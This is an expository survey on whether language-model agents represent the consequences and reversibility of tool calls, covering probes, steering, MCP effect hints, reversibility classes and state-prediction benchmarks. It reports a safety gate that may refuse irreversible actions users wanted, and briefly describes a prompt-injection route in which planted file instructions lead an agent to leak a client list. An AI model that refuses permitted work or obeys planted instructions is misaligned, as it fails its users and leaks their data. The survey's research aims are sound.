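# Do Language Model Agents Represent the Consequences and Reversibility of Their Actions?

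## Agents, tool calls and four ways to ask what a model represents

A language model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step, it either writes an answer or makes a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function. Depending on its tools, an agent can search a company's files, rewrite them, email customers, issue refunds or wipe a server. Some of these actions are easy to undo, but others are permanent, and a few do serious damage.

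Does the model inside an agent represent the consequences of its calls? That is, does anything in the model distinguish between a call that reads data and one that destroys it, and does that distinction affect which call the model makes? "Represents" has several meanings, so two people watching the same agent can disagree about whether it "knew" a deletion was dangerous and both be right.

### How an agent acts

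Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for Claude developers, describes the basic tool-use loop. The developer's application sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with ordinary text or with a structured request that contains a tool's name and its arguments. If the model requests a tool, the application runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then replies again, and the process repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

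The model therefore never runs anything. It outputs text in a fixed format, and another program carries out the action that the text specifies. The model receives the developer's description of a tool before the call and the returned result afterwards, but not the tool's code. If a function called "archive" actually deletes, the model may have no way to detect this before the deletion happens.

Take an office assistant, a constructed example, with four tools:

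| Tool | Developer's description | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| read_file | Returns the contents of a file | path |
| edit_file | Replaces the contents of a file | path, new text |
| send_email | Sends an email | recipient, subject, body |
| delete_database | Deletes a database | database name |

A manager writes that the company is nearly out of storage and asks the assistant to sort it out before Monday. The assistant could read a usage report, edit a settings file so that old logs expire sooner, email a colleague to ask what can go, or delete a database called clients_2019.

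The model sees all four options in the same format. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a tool definition includes a name, a plain-text description, a schema for the inputs and, optionally, example inputs. None of these fields is reserved for the tool's effects. The software pastes the definitions into the prompt, so the deletion tool is a few lines of text like the others, and calling it takes a name and one short string, as reading a file does. Anthropic also advises developers to merge related operations into one tool with an "action" input, since a shorter list is easier to choose from. An assistant built that way might have a single database tool, and its calls for listing and deleting would differ by one word in one argument.

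The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, is similarly uniform. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), one message format lists the tools and another calls any of them. The protocol also allows effect labels, which declare what a tool does to the world. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside parties. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive by default. But many servers ship without labels, the programs that connect to them vary in how strictly they apply the default, and a server can mislabel its own tools. Programs most often use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. This check is useful, but it happens outside the model, which still has to work out the effect of most calls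 from names, descriptions and context.

### Four meanings of "the model represents the risk"

Suppose the assistant is about to choose its next call, and deleting clients_2019 is one of the candidates. "The model represents the risk" could mean any of the following:

- It says so. Asked whether the deletion is risky, the model answers yes. This answer is its stated judgment.
- The information is readable. Someone who inspects the model's internal numbers at that moment can work out from them that the deletion is risky.
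- The information has causal influence. If it were different, the model's preference among the four calls would be different too.
- The model acts accordingly. It leaves the database alone, or asks first.

Philosophers have proposed criteria for when an internal state counts as a representation. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three: the state carries information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can in principle misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) likewise requires that the system be able to use the information and that the state play a part in the mechanism behind the system's behaviour. Both require more than information that can be read from the state. Harding's third criterion matters here because, if a state represents risk, an error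 in that state should help explain why an agent destroyed something it took to be disposable.

In the office example, the assistant can represent risk in one of the four senses without representing it in another. When asked in a separate conversation about deleting a client database, the assistant calls it risky, but the question itself brought up the subject. Midway through the storage task, nothing has brought it up, and the internal state just before the call may hold no trace of risk. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this possibility information loss in *Says Block, Still Acts*, but their experiments on three models count against it as a general explanation. The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested models on which of two things causes the other, and found that the answer was readable inside models whose yes-or-no replies failed to express it.

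Researchers may also be able to read information that the model doesn't use. For example, the word "delete" in a tool's name leaves a trace in the model's internal numbers, and a researcher can detect that trace even if the later stages of the computation don't depend on it.

Causal influence, in turn, can be real and still too weak. Chen and colleagues measure action preference with a margin:

margin = ℓ(target call) − log Σ exp ℓ(alternative call)

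Here ℓ is the log probability that the model assigns to the text of a call, adjusted for length, and the sum runs over the alternatives. A positive margin means that the target outweighs all the alternatives combined. Suppose the assistant's margin for deleting the database is 2.0 without information about risk and 0.5 with it (invented numbers). The information greatly reduces the margin, but the assistant still prefers to delete the database because the margin is positive.

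An assistant's leaving the database alone is poor evidence that it represents the consequences of deletion in any of the other three senses. Perhaps it favours tools near the top of the list, and delete_database comes last. Yetman makes the general point with a driver who has to reach her children's school from an unfamiliar starting point. If she gets there, she may have a map in her head, but she may also have tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to work in that town. Failure is just as ambiguous, since a driver with a perfect map can still meet a closed road. Varying the conditions, for example by shuffling or renaming the tools, helps to separate these explanations. But Yetman argues that behaviour alone never quite settles which one is correct, which is why researchers also want to examine the model's internal workings.

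### Looking inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each position it computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. Qwen3-32B, one of the models that Chen and colleagues studied, has 64 layers, and each hidden state contains 5,120 numbers. For an agent, the natural place to look is the end of the prompt, when the model has processed everything but has not yet begun the tool call. Chen and colleagues use the final token, while Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, average over the last 32. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for models whose developers publish them. People can't read raw hidden states directly. Machine-learning researchers routinely call them "representations", but that usage would cover every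 intermediate step of the computation, so the label doesn't establish that a model represents the consequences or reversibility of its actions.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from hidden states. To build one for risk, researchers collect hidden states from many moments just before a call, label each call as risky or not, and fit a formula such as

p(risky) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on new cases, the information is present in a form that a very simple reader can extract. The simplicity matters, because a powerful classifier might do the hard part itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a check that Hewitt and Liang devised: train the same kind of probe on randomized labels and subtract its accuracy from the real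 probe's. A small difference suggests that the probe is memorizing.

A probe can also detect a property that is merely correlated with the intended one. Yetman recounts an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true from false statements using a LLaMA model's hidden states. Accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. A probe for irreversible actions could similarly turn out to detect the word "delete". A stricter test, which *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) terms strong decodability, is to change the facts on which the property depends and apply the same probe without retraining. For the office assistant, one might keep the tool and the database name but add that a tested backup exists, then check whether the probe's output changes. If the probe fails, the model may still hold the information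 in a form that this probe cannot extract. Even a probe that passes every test does not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without labels. This separate network converts each hidden state h into a much longer list of numbers, z = φ(Wh + b), from which it can rebuild h. Nearly all the entries of z are zero, and each entry is a feature. A person or another language model names a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Tatsat and Shater used such features to predict the risk of a tool call in Google's Gemma 3 27B, and several of those they found most useful had names related to passwords and logins. These names are more informative than a score alone, but they only summarize examples, and a feature for passwords is not the same as a feature for danger.

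Features improve legibility more than accuracy. Tatsat and Shater's probes on plain hidden states predicted better than their feature-based ones on held-out data from the same source, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites broader evaluations in which features did not consistently beat simple linear methods. Finding information in features also doesn't show that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true/false probe into features and removed selected ones from the model's computation. Removing features chosen partly for how they activate changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the features that lined up best with the probe.

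Steering tests influence directly. Researchers add a direction v to the hidden state, changing h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. A standard example is Othello-GPT, a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. According to Yetman, Nanda and colleagues found a probe that read which player held each square, then edited the hidden states to flip a square from one player to the other, and the predicted moves changed to match the edited board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats this kind of result as strong evidence that the model itself uses the information, not just the probe. In the office example, researchers would add a supposed "cannot be undone" direction and check whether the margin for deletion falls. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) instead erases the information and checks whether performance suffers.

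A positive result needs a control, because a large enough push in almost any direction may disturb the output. Chen and colleagues compare against random pushes of the same size. They also swap in hidden states that the model produced on its own in a matched scenario, which guards against effects that appear only with artificial hidden states.

When steering along a direction fails, the model may still use the property being tested. The direction may be a bad choice. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), ordinary probes found directions that had little effect on later computation, and restricting the probes to directions with more effect made steering work much better. The model may also have two routes to the same decision, so that blocking one changes nothing. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) cites a comparison in which one common steering method became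 less effective as models grew, so results from the models in these agent studies, which have 20 to 32 billion parameters, may not carry over to much larger ones. Still, reading a property and then steering with it is a stricter test than doing either alone, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues.

### Harm, reversibility and authorization

"Risk" has so far covered three questions about a tool call. Will it leave someone worse off? Can the agent or its user fully restore the earlier state before any outsider has seen or acted on the change? Has someone with the right to approve the call done so?

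A tool call's authorization, reversibility and harmfulness vary independently. If the manager asks the assistant to delete an empty test database that has no backup, the call is authorized and irreversible, but it harms nobody. An email ordering lunch is also irreversible once the caterer has read it. Raising a colleague's salary without permission in a spreadsheet with version history is unauthorized, but easy to reverse until payroll runs. If the manager orders the assistant to send the client list to a competitor, the call is authorized but still harms the clients.

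Some of these answers are not in the call. Two users can trigger the same deletion with the same arguments, one with permission and one without, so the Model Context Protocol specification advises servers that identify their callers to check permission on every call that refers to stored data. Harm can also depend on the other tools in the session. The protocol's maintainers use Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. With only read_file and send_email, the office assistant could leak the client list if one of the files it reads contains planted instructions. None of the protocol's four effect labels covers reversibility, since a destructive change may or may not have a backup.

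Researchers' definitions differ accordingly. Chen and colleagues study authorization, so they call an action safe if it complies with the scenario's stated policy. By this definition, deleting clients_2019 is safe if the policy allows it, even if there is no backup. They focus on calls that would run but that the policy forbids, so that a model can't appear cautious merely because the call was impossible. Tatsat and Shater sort calls by keyword, rating lookups as low risk, limited writes as medium, and authentication, outbound communication and dangerous execution as high. The lunch order counts as high risk under this scheme.

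## What makes an action reversible

An action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the state before it. Researchers in automated planning and reinforcement learning defined this precisely long before language models could call tools, and they ran into difficulties that also apply to tool calls. The agent may be unable to find such a sequence even when one exists, or restoring the earlier state may destroy work that someone else has done in the meantime.

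### Getting back to the earlier state

In classical planning, a state is a set of facts that hold, and an action adds some facts and removes others. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action a "uniformly reversible" over a set of states S if a single sequence of actions π undoes it in all of them:

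π[a[s]] = s, for every s in S in which a is applicable

Here a[s] is the state after the action, and π[a[s]] is the state after the undo sequence has run as well.

The single-sequence requirement excludes some actions that anyone who remembers the earlier state could undo. For example, an action might make a fact true whether or not it was true before. If the fact was false, removing it undoes the action. If it was already true, the action changed nothing, and removing the fact would do damage. No single sequence handles both cases, so the action isn't uniformly reversible. The office assistant's edit_file tool works the same way. It replaces a file's contents whatever they were, and neither the call nor the new file contains the old text. Undoing the edit therefore takes a record of the old text, such as a backup.

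Whether an action is reversible also depends on the set of states, S. This set may include every conceivable state, only the states reachable from a given start, or only the states that meet a condition such as "a backup exists". Editing a file can be reversible when S includes only states with a backup but not when S includes every state, so the claim "edit_file is reversible" is incomplete without S.

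Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, allows for degrees. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define how reachable state y is from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

where π is now a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps that policy needs to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. R is 0 if there is no way to get there. An obvious penalty for irreversible actions is then 1 − R, with y as the state to get back to. But this penalty reaches its maximum at the first irreversible step, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every state x that the agent could otherwise have reached:

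d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline for comparison, and S is the set of all states. Suppose a folder holds three files without backups, and deletion is the only possible change. There are eight states, one for each combination of surviving files. With γ = 1, deleting one file makes four of the eight states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and deleting two makes six unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. The simple penalty is 1 in both cases. Relative reachability weights all states equally, so deleting the client list gets the same penalty as deleting an old lunch menu.

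Some tasks require an irreversible action, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, so Krakovna and colleagues subtract their penalty from the task reward rather than forbid irreversible actions outright.

The choice of baseline state, s′, matters as much as the formula. If s′ is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent takes the dish off the belt because eating it is irreversible. If s′ is the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to break because it would have broken anyway. In the experiments, comparing each state with the result of skipping only the latest action avoided both behaviours, provided that the penalty also covered delayed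 effects.

Reachability assumes the best possible policy, which the agent may not have. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train a second policy whose only job is to return to the start. The agent carries out an action a in state s only if

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, Q_reset is the estimated probability that the reset will work. When Q_reset is below the threshold Q_min, the agent skips the action and the reset policy takes over. In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening the task. Eysenbach and colleagues treat a state as irreversible once the reset policy has failed a set number of times. This classification depends on the agent's skill as well as the state, so a better reset policy might succeed.

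Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate reversibility from the order of events. They train a model to put randomly chosen pairs of events from recorded behaviour into chronological order. If whole vases always come before broken ones, the change is probably irreversible. If a light sometimes goes from off to on and sometimes from on to off, the model can't predict which state came first, and the change is probably reversible. The method needs no human labels, but its estimates depend on what happened in the recordings. If nobody in a recorded office ever restores a backup, every deletion looks permanent. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that a fixed time window hides longer return paths, and proposes a running estimate based on whether the agent returns to a state within K steps.

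A language model agent can't practise deleting the clients_2019 database to find out whether it can undo the deletion. It has to judge this from a description before its first attempt. Its actions also affect people. For example, an email changes what its reader knows, and no reset policy can undo that.

### Restoration, compensation and disclosure

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, adapt reversibility to tool calls. They set three requirements for exact restoration:

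- There is a full record of the prior state, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the call.
- The agent or its user already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

An audit log might hold every old value without giving the assistant a way to restore them. If only the IT department is authorized to restore last night's backup of clients_2019, the assistant can't use that backup to undo its own action.

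Waghmare and Sufi sort calls into five classes, and their registry gives a draft class to each of 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers:

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, since the call changes no outside state | 333 |
| R1 | Restorable | Writing back the recorded state, with all three requirements met | 31 |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action that reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | 18 |
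| R3 | Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 |
| R4 | Irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | 115 |

A tool's class in the registry reflects its broadest effect, and rules about the arguments can lower that class for narrower calls. These rules have to be cautious. For example, they don't assign R0 to a database query just because it begins with SELECT, the command for reading, since a query can call functions that do more than read. An unrecognized tool counts as R4.

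The boundary between R1 and R2 separates restoration from compensation. Restoration brings the old state back, while compensation leaves a difference that the user has agreed to accept. A refund, for example, returns the money but leaves two entries on the bank statement and perhaps a fee. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, put a number on the difference. An action with an exact inverse scores w, the confidence that a human curator has in that inverse, and an action with only a compensating one scores

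w × (1 − loss)

where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee. A sequence scores as low as its weakest step, so a single irreversible step brings it to 0. With w = 1 and a loss of 0.25 (invented numbers), a booking that the customer can cancel for a fee scores 0.75. The system refuses any call that scores below 0.80, so it would block this booking just as it blocks a permanent deletion. In simulated customer service, the gate raised the average task reward for four of six models on airline tasks and lowered it for five of six on retail tasks. Task reward doesn't measure prevented harm, and Kang and colleagues don't establish the cause of the split. It may be the omelette problem again, with the gate refusing irreversible actions that the customer wanted.

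To compensate for an action, an agent needs to know whether the action took effect. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that sends a payment and gets no confirmation. If it issues a refund to be safe, and the payment never went through, the refund is a new mistake. The paper also shows how a task can become irreversible even though each call looks reasonable. An agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the agent over budget. It cancels the hotel, but the flight turns out to be non-refundable.

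Disclosure is the firmest limit on reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi class the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, and no backup or local exception can lower that class. Trofimov and Novikov illustrate the reason with a supplier who acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws. Withdrawing the offer does not undo what the supplier has already done, so the only real control is over whether and when to send it. Many changes also notify people incidentally, such as moving a meeting, which emails everyone invited. Waghmare and Sufi class these by the underlying change but note that a reviewer who counted every notification might choose a higher class.

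### Testing the undo

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some standard ways of undoing a change on small synthetic files, databases and web pages. In the file experiment, a program saved a copy of a text file before the agent edited it. If nobody touched the file afterwards, writing the copy back restored every byte. If a colleague had since edited a different paragraph, writing the copy back erased the colleague's work in all four test files. The undo was still perfect by the plain definition, because the file returned to its earlier state. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

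The database tests used SQLite, a small database engine. The agent created a table, and the obvious undo was to drop it. That worked for a plain table. For a table with automatically numbered rows, SQLite also creates an internal table to keep count, which remained, empty, after the drop. The undo failed only if this internal table counts as part of the state. The result was worse when someone had added a row to the new table before the drop, because that row was lost even though the database matched its original state exactly.

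The registry's R1 label for a commit in Git, a version-control system, did not hold in every case. A commit records a snapshot of a project, and a soft reset moves the project's history back to before the commit while leaving the files as they are. For an ordinary commit, the reset restored everything the researchers measured. They then tried it during a merge, when Git is combining two lines of work and keeps markers to show that the merge is unfinished. The reset restored the history, the staged changes and the files, but not the markers, so Git no longer treated the merge as pending. If a colleague had committed something after the agent did, undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

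Preparation can also make recovery possible. The registry puts write_query, a tool for changing database rows, in R4. The change takes effect before the call returns, so a later rollback command cannot undo it. But when the researchers saved the old values first, they could restore the row with a reverse update, which left the row unchanged if someone had modified it in the meantime.

Identical calls can differ in whether they are reversible. Reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored a draft in a richer editor.

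An action's class therefore depends on more than the tool's name. It also depends on the call's arguments, such as the type of table, on circumstances at the time, such as the pending merge and the saved values, and on later events, such as the colleague's edit. None of these experiments varied authority, but under the definition it also affects the class. The same deletion can be R1 for an administrator who can restore the backup and R3 for an assistant that has to ask an administrator to do it. The researchers picked these cases to probe particular claims, so the results show that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

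### What the protocol's hints can express

The Model Context Protocol has four true-or-false labels, called hints, for a tool's effects. One hint marks a tool as destructive, and the protocol's C# reference contrasts destructive updates with purely additive ones. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, so a developer can honestly mark it as non-destructive. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) classes sending an email as destructive in its own scheme because the recipients have read it. The hint about outside parties partly covers the email, but it doesn't distinguish a message from a booking that the user can cancel for a fee.

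The hints don't specify how to undo a call, who may undo it, for how long or at what cost. Trofimov and Novikov add that they also don't specify how an agent can check whether a call took effect, or whether the agent can delay an effect until the rest of the task is settled. Because a hint is part of the tool's definition, a single value has to cover every argument and circumstance. A working group has asked whether servers should determine some hints at the time of the call, which would at least let those hints vary with the arguments.

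The list of hints is deliberately short. When the protocol's developers first discussed them, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a program could use a flag it can't trust. The compromise was to treat every flag as a hint, and Model Context Protocol now argues that anything whose value depends on being true needs enforcement elsewhere. A promise that the user can undo a call needs such enforcement, because a false promise could lead someone to approve a permanent deletion.

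To see what the hints miss, Waghmare and Sufi translated them into their own classes. A read-only tool became R0. Any other tool that reaches outside parties became R4, and the rest became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. No combination of hints gives R2. Of the 481 tools with hints that they could compare, 118 got a different class from the one in the registry. If an agent had to ask for approval before using any tool classed R2 or higher, relying on the hints would make it skip approval for 20 tools that the registry puts at R2 or above, and ask for approval for 41 that the registry puts below R2. Ten tools classed as irreversible in the registry were read-only according to their hints.

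Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools on remote servers and found at least one hint on 74.0% of them. But a single publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools, all with every hint filled in, and without that publisher the figure falls to 52.8%. Only 3.1% of all the tools were marked as destructive. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 locally installed servers at random, got 195 to start, and found no hints on 58.8% of the 2,766 tools on those 195. Developers labelled either all of a server's tools or none, which suggests that a missing hint depends more on the developer's habits than on the tool. Even a carefully chosen hint may not reach the model, as Kovalenko and Redchych found with their own first models.

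### How settled the labels are

The 118 differences don't show which side is right, because the registry is itself a draft that its developers wrote and checked with AI assistance. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 of its tools, a sample that deliberately included every R1 and R2 entry. For 139 of them Sufi approved classes that an AI had proposed, in batches, and two tools stayed unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The review was neither blind nor independent, so it doesn't measure how well people agree. Broken down by class, though, it shows where the labels are weakest:

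| Registry class | Hints give the same class | Review gives the same class |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 280 of 303 | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 7 of 28 | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 3 of 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 73 of 98 | 30 of 34 |

The review left the class unchanged for 58 of the 68 tools in the two extreme classes, but for only 17 of the 80 in the three classes between them. Of the 31 tools listed as restorable in the registry, one stayed in R1, 15 moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. According to Waghmare and Sufi, the differences include assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change, who can carry out the recovery and whether to allow for possible failures. Some were plain errors, such as when the AI suggested R0 for a browser search tool and overlooked an option that writes the results to a file.

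The disputed classes make up a much larger share of the sample than of the registry. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match from 51% to about 74%, almost entirely because of read-only tools and plainly irreversible ones.

This affects how to score a model's judgment of reversibility. A model that answered R0 for every tool would agree with the registry 62% of the time, so overall accuracy means little without a breakdown by class. When a model disagrees with an R1, R2 or R3 label, the label may be wrong. A fair question also has to state whether a copy exists, who can restore it, who has seen the change and what has happened since, because the answer depends on these facts. Without them, several answers are defensible, and a model that asks about the backup has arguably understood the problem better than one that picks a class.

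Comparing pairs of cases avoids some of this difficulty. The backup test suggested earlier for probes also works as a question to the model, which should rate the deletion of clients_2019 as harder to undo when there is no backup. Reviewers might disagree on the exact class of each case but would have little reason to dispute which is harder to undo.

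## Predicting what a tool call will change

A model can predict what some tools, such as delete_database, will do from their names alone. But a tool called close_account might only freeze a record, or it might erase the customer's history, cancel open orders and send an email. To judge whether such a call is reversible, a model has to predict what it will change, including effects that aren't stated in the call.

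### Scoring a forecast against execution

Researchers test this ability with next-state prediction. The model receives a state s and an action a and predicts the next state, s′. The researchers also run the action and compare the result with the prediction. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, ask the model for a list of expected changes, Δ̂, and count it as correct only if

Apply(s, Δ̂) = s′

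The match has to be exact. If closing an account also writes a log entry and the model leaves that out, the prediction fails.

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) traces this kind of test to a 2024 benchmark built from text games, on which the strongest models of the time had only modest accuracy when an action changed something non-trivial. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, repeated the exercise with newer models in five environments. They also trained small models on recordings from each one. The table gives the percentage of exact matches:

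| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | GPT-5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7 | 77.0 | 67.1 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8 | 73.1 | 49.4 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7 | 49.1 | 44.3 | 70.6 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench (tool calls) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

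The zeros for tool calls overstate how poorly the models predict, since a tool's reply can be worded in many ways and only one wording counts as correct. A small model improves greatly when it is familiar with an environment. Agents are usually unfamiliar with a company's own tools, so the untrained columns are probably the better guide to how well they would predict what those tools change.

Single-step accuracy doesn't guarantee accuracy over a whole task. Li and colleagues had agents complete tasks in an environment simulated by the trained Qwen model, then replayed their actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents that worked in the real environment from the start, compared with 67% as often in the web shop.

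*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) extends the test to terminals, web pages, phones and Model Context Protocol tools. A judge model compares each of 2,170 predictions with the real output and scores it on five criteria. A Qwen model trained to make these predictions averaged 58.71 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 averaged 58.25, with a wider gap on terminals (57.73 against 53.69). A well-formatted reply with a wrong value still earns points for its format, so these scores aren't success rates. Scores were lowest on factual accuracy.

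### The changes that models miss

Liu and colleagues tested seven models on 400 tool calls. Each prompt contained the complete stored state and the tool's code, so the models had nothing to remember or look up. When a call changed nothing, all seven models predicted the resulting state correctly at least 99% of the time. When a call changed something, they were right 10% to 23% of the time, or 19% to 25% with reasoning switched on. For calls that made exactly five changes, no model was right more than 4% of the time.

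The models were often much better at predicting the tool's reply than the resulting state. When there were five changes, GLM-5 predicted the reply correctly in 90% of cases and the state in 2%. An agent that checks a plan by predicting only the tool's reply could therefore miss problems with the plan's effects on the state.

Some of these failures matter little for reversibility. In one case, Qwen3.5 identified all five fields that would change and failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. Values that exist only at run time, such as timestamps, appeared in about a quarter of the failed cases with three or more changes. The number of changes is also only a rough measure of difficulty. Six models correctly predicted the effects of a call that blocked ten consecutive dates in a calendar, because the changes followed one pattern.

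Leaving out newly created items is more worrying. In failed predictions for calls that should have made three or more changes, including creating a new item, the models left out that item 68% to 79% of the time. For example, five models omitted the log record created by a call that returned a piece of equipment. That omission is harmless, but leaving out an email to a customer would make an irreversible call look reversible.

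*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 20 newer models, this time without giving them the current state. Average success across the models was 43.49% when the action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only things named in the action, and 5.10% when it also changed something unnamed. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 49.57% of all 1,632 items correct and 34.29% of those with unnamed changes. Grok 4.6 came second, with 28.13% overall.

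The drop has other possible causes. Nearly all the items with unnamed changes are long synthetic audits, in which the model has to follow hundreds of earlier steps and one wrong value fails the whole answer. The averages also count 3,696 refusals by four Claude models as failures.

### Must a capable agent contain a model of its environment?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents need predictions under certain conditions, even though their success at long tasks despite scores like these might suggest otherwise.

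The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and a fixed probability P that action a leads from state s to state s′. The agent pursues goals made of up to n subgoals in sequence. It doesn't have to be perfect. For each goal, its chance of success only has to be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

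|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. A competent agent chooses the way more likely to succeed, so each choice shows which probability is higher, and a series of choices narrows down the probabilities. If P is 0.5, n is 51 and δ is 0, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value, and longer goals tighten this bound.

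This is a good reason to expect capable agents to know the usual effects of their actions, but not to expect them to know about rare disasters. Suppose a clean-up command has a 0.001 chance of wiping a live database. With the same n and δ, the bound is about 0.006, six times that probability, so an agent could treat the disaster as impossible and still be consistent with the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state, which means every action can be undone. Deleting the only copy of a file breaks this assumption.

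Richens and colleagues show that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no model of its environment. They also note that the theorem shows the information is present in the agent's pattern of choices, but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem's conditions on competence may be stricter than necessary, though. In a small simulated environment, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, which is closer to an office assistant's position.

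### Knowing the command but not the state

An agent that can't see the whole state has to estimate it from the history h of what it has done and read. If b(s) is the probability it gives to being in state s, its forecast is

p(s′ | h, a) = Σ b(s) P(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over the possible current states. The forecast can fail because P is wrong, which is a mistake about what the command does, or because b is wrong, which is a mistake about what the command will act on. The office assistant may know exactly what delete_database does and still wrongly believe that clients_2019 is an old archive when the company's website reads from it every minute. Mistaken beliefs of this kind also play a part in real deletion incidents.

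Liu and colleagues supplied the current state so that they could study mistakes about commands separately from mistakes about the state. In one case, a call added three wildlife sightings, and three models predicted that the tool would reject valid latitudes such as 38.75, although its code had no rule against them. Models could still get the state wrong when it was supplied. One prompt listed a task as "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted an error on the grounds that the task was already complete.

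Saban and colleagues give an example of the opposite mistake. An audit depended on a number that earlier actions had set or changed 49 times over 720 turns without ever displaying it. GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct value, 89. Grok 4.6 got 262, then applied all the rules correctly to that wrong number. In the 22 items the researchers read closely, differences between models came mostly from how well they tracked values like this one.

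This matters for destructive calls because, for example, the same delete command removes different files depending on the current directory. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) point out in *CAREFUL-BENCH* that the checker of a widely used tool-calling benchmark ignores the current directory, so an agent can move to the wrong one without losing marks unless a later call exposes the error.

Better documentation can correct an agent's misunderstanding of a command, but an agent with a mistaken belief about the state needs to inspect the state before acting, for example by checking which programs are connected to clients_2019.

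### When the agent cannot tell what happened

An agent can be wrong about the effect of its own last call. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes two runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 made a $200 payment and received a server error, although the payment had gone through. It checked the list of payments in one run and sent the money again in the other.

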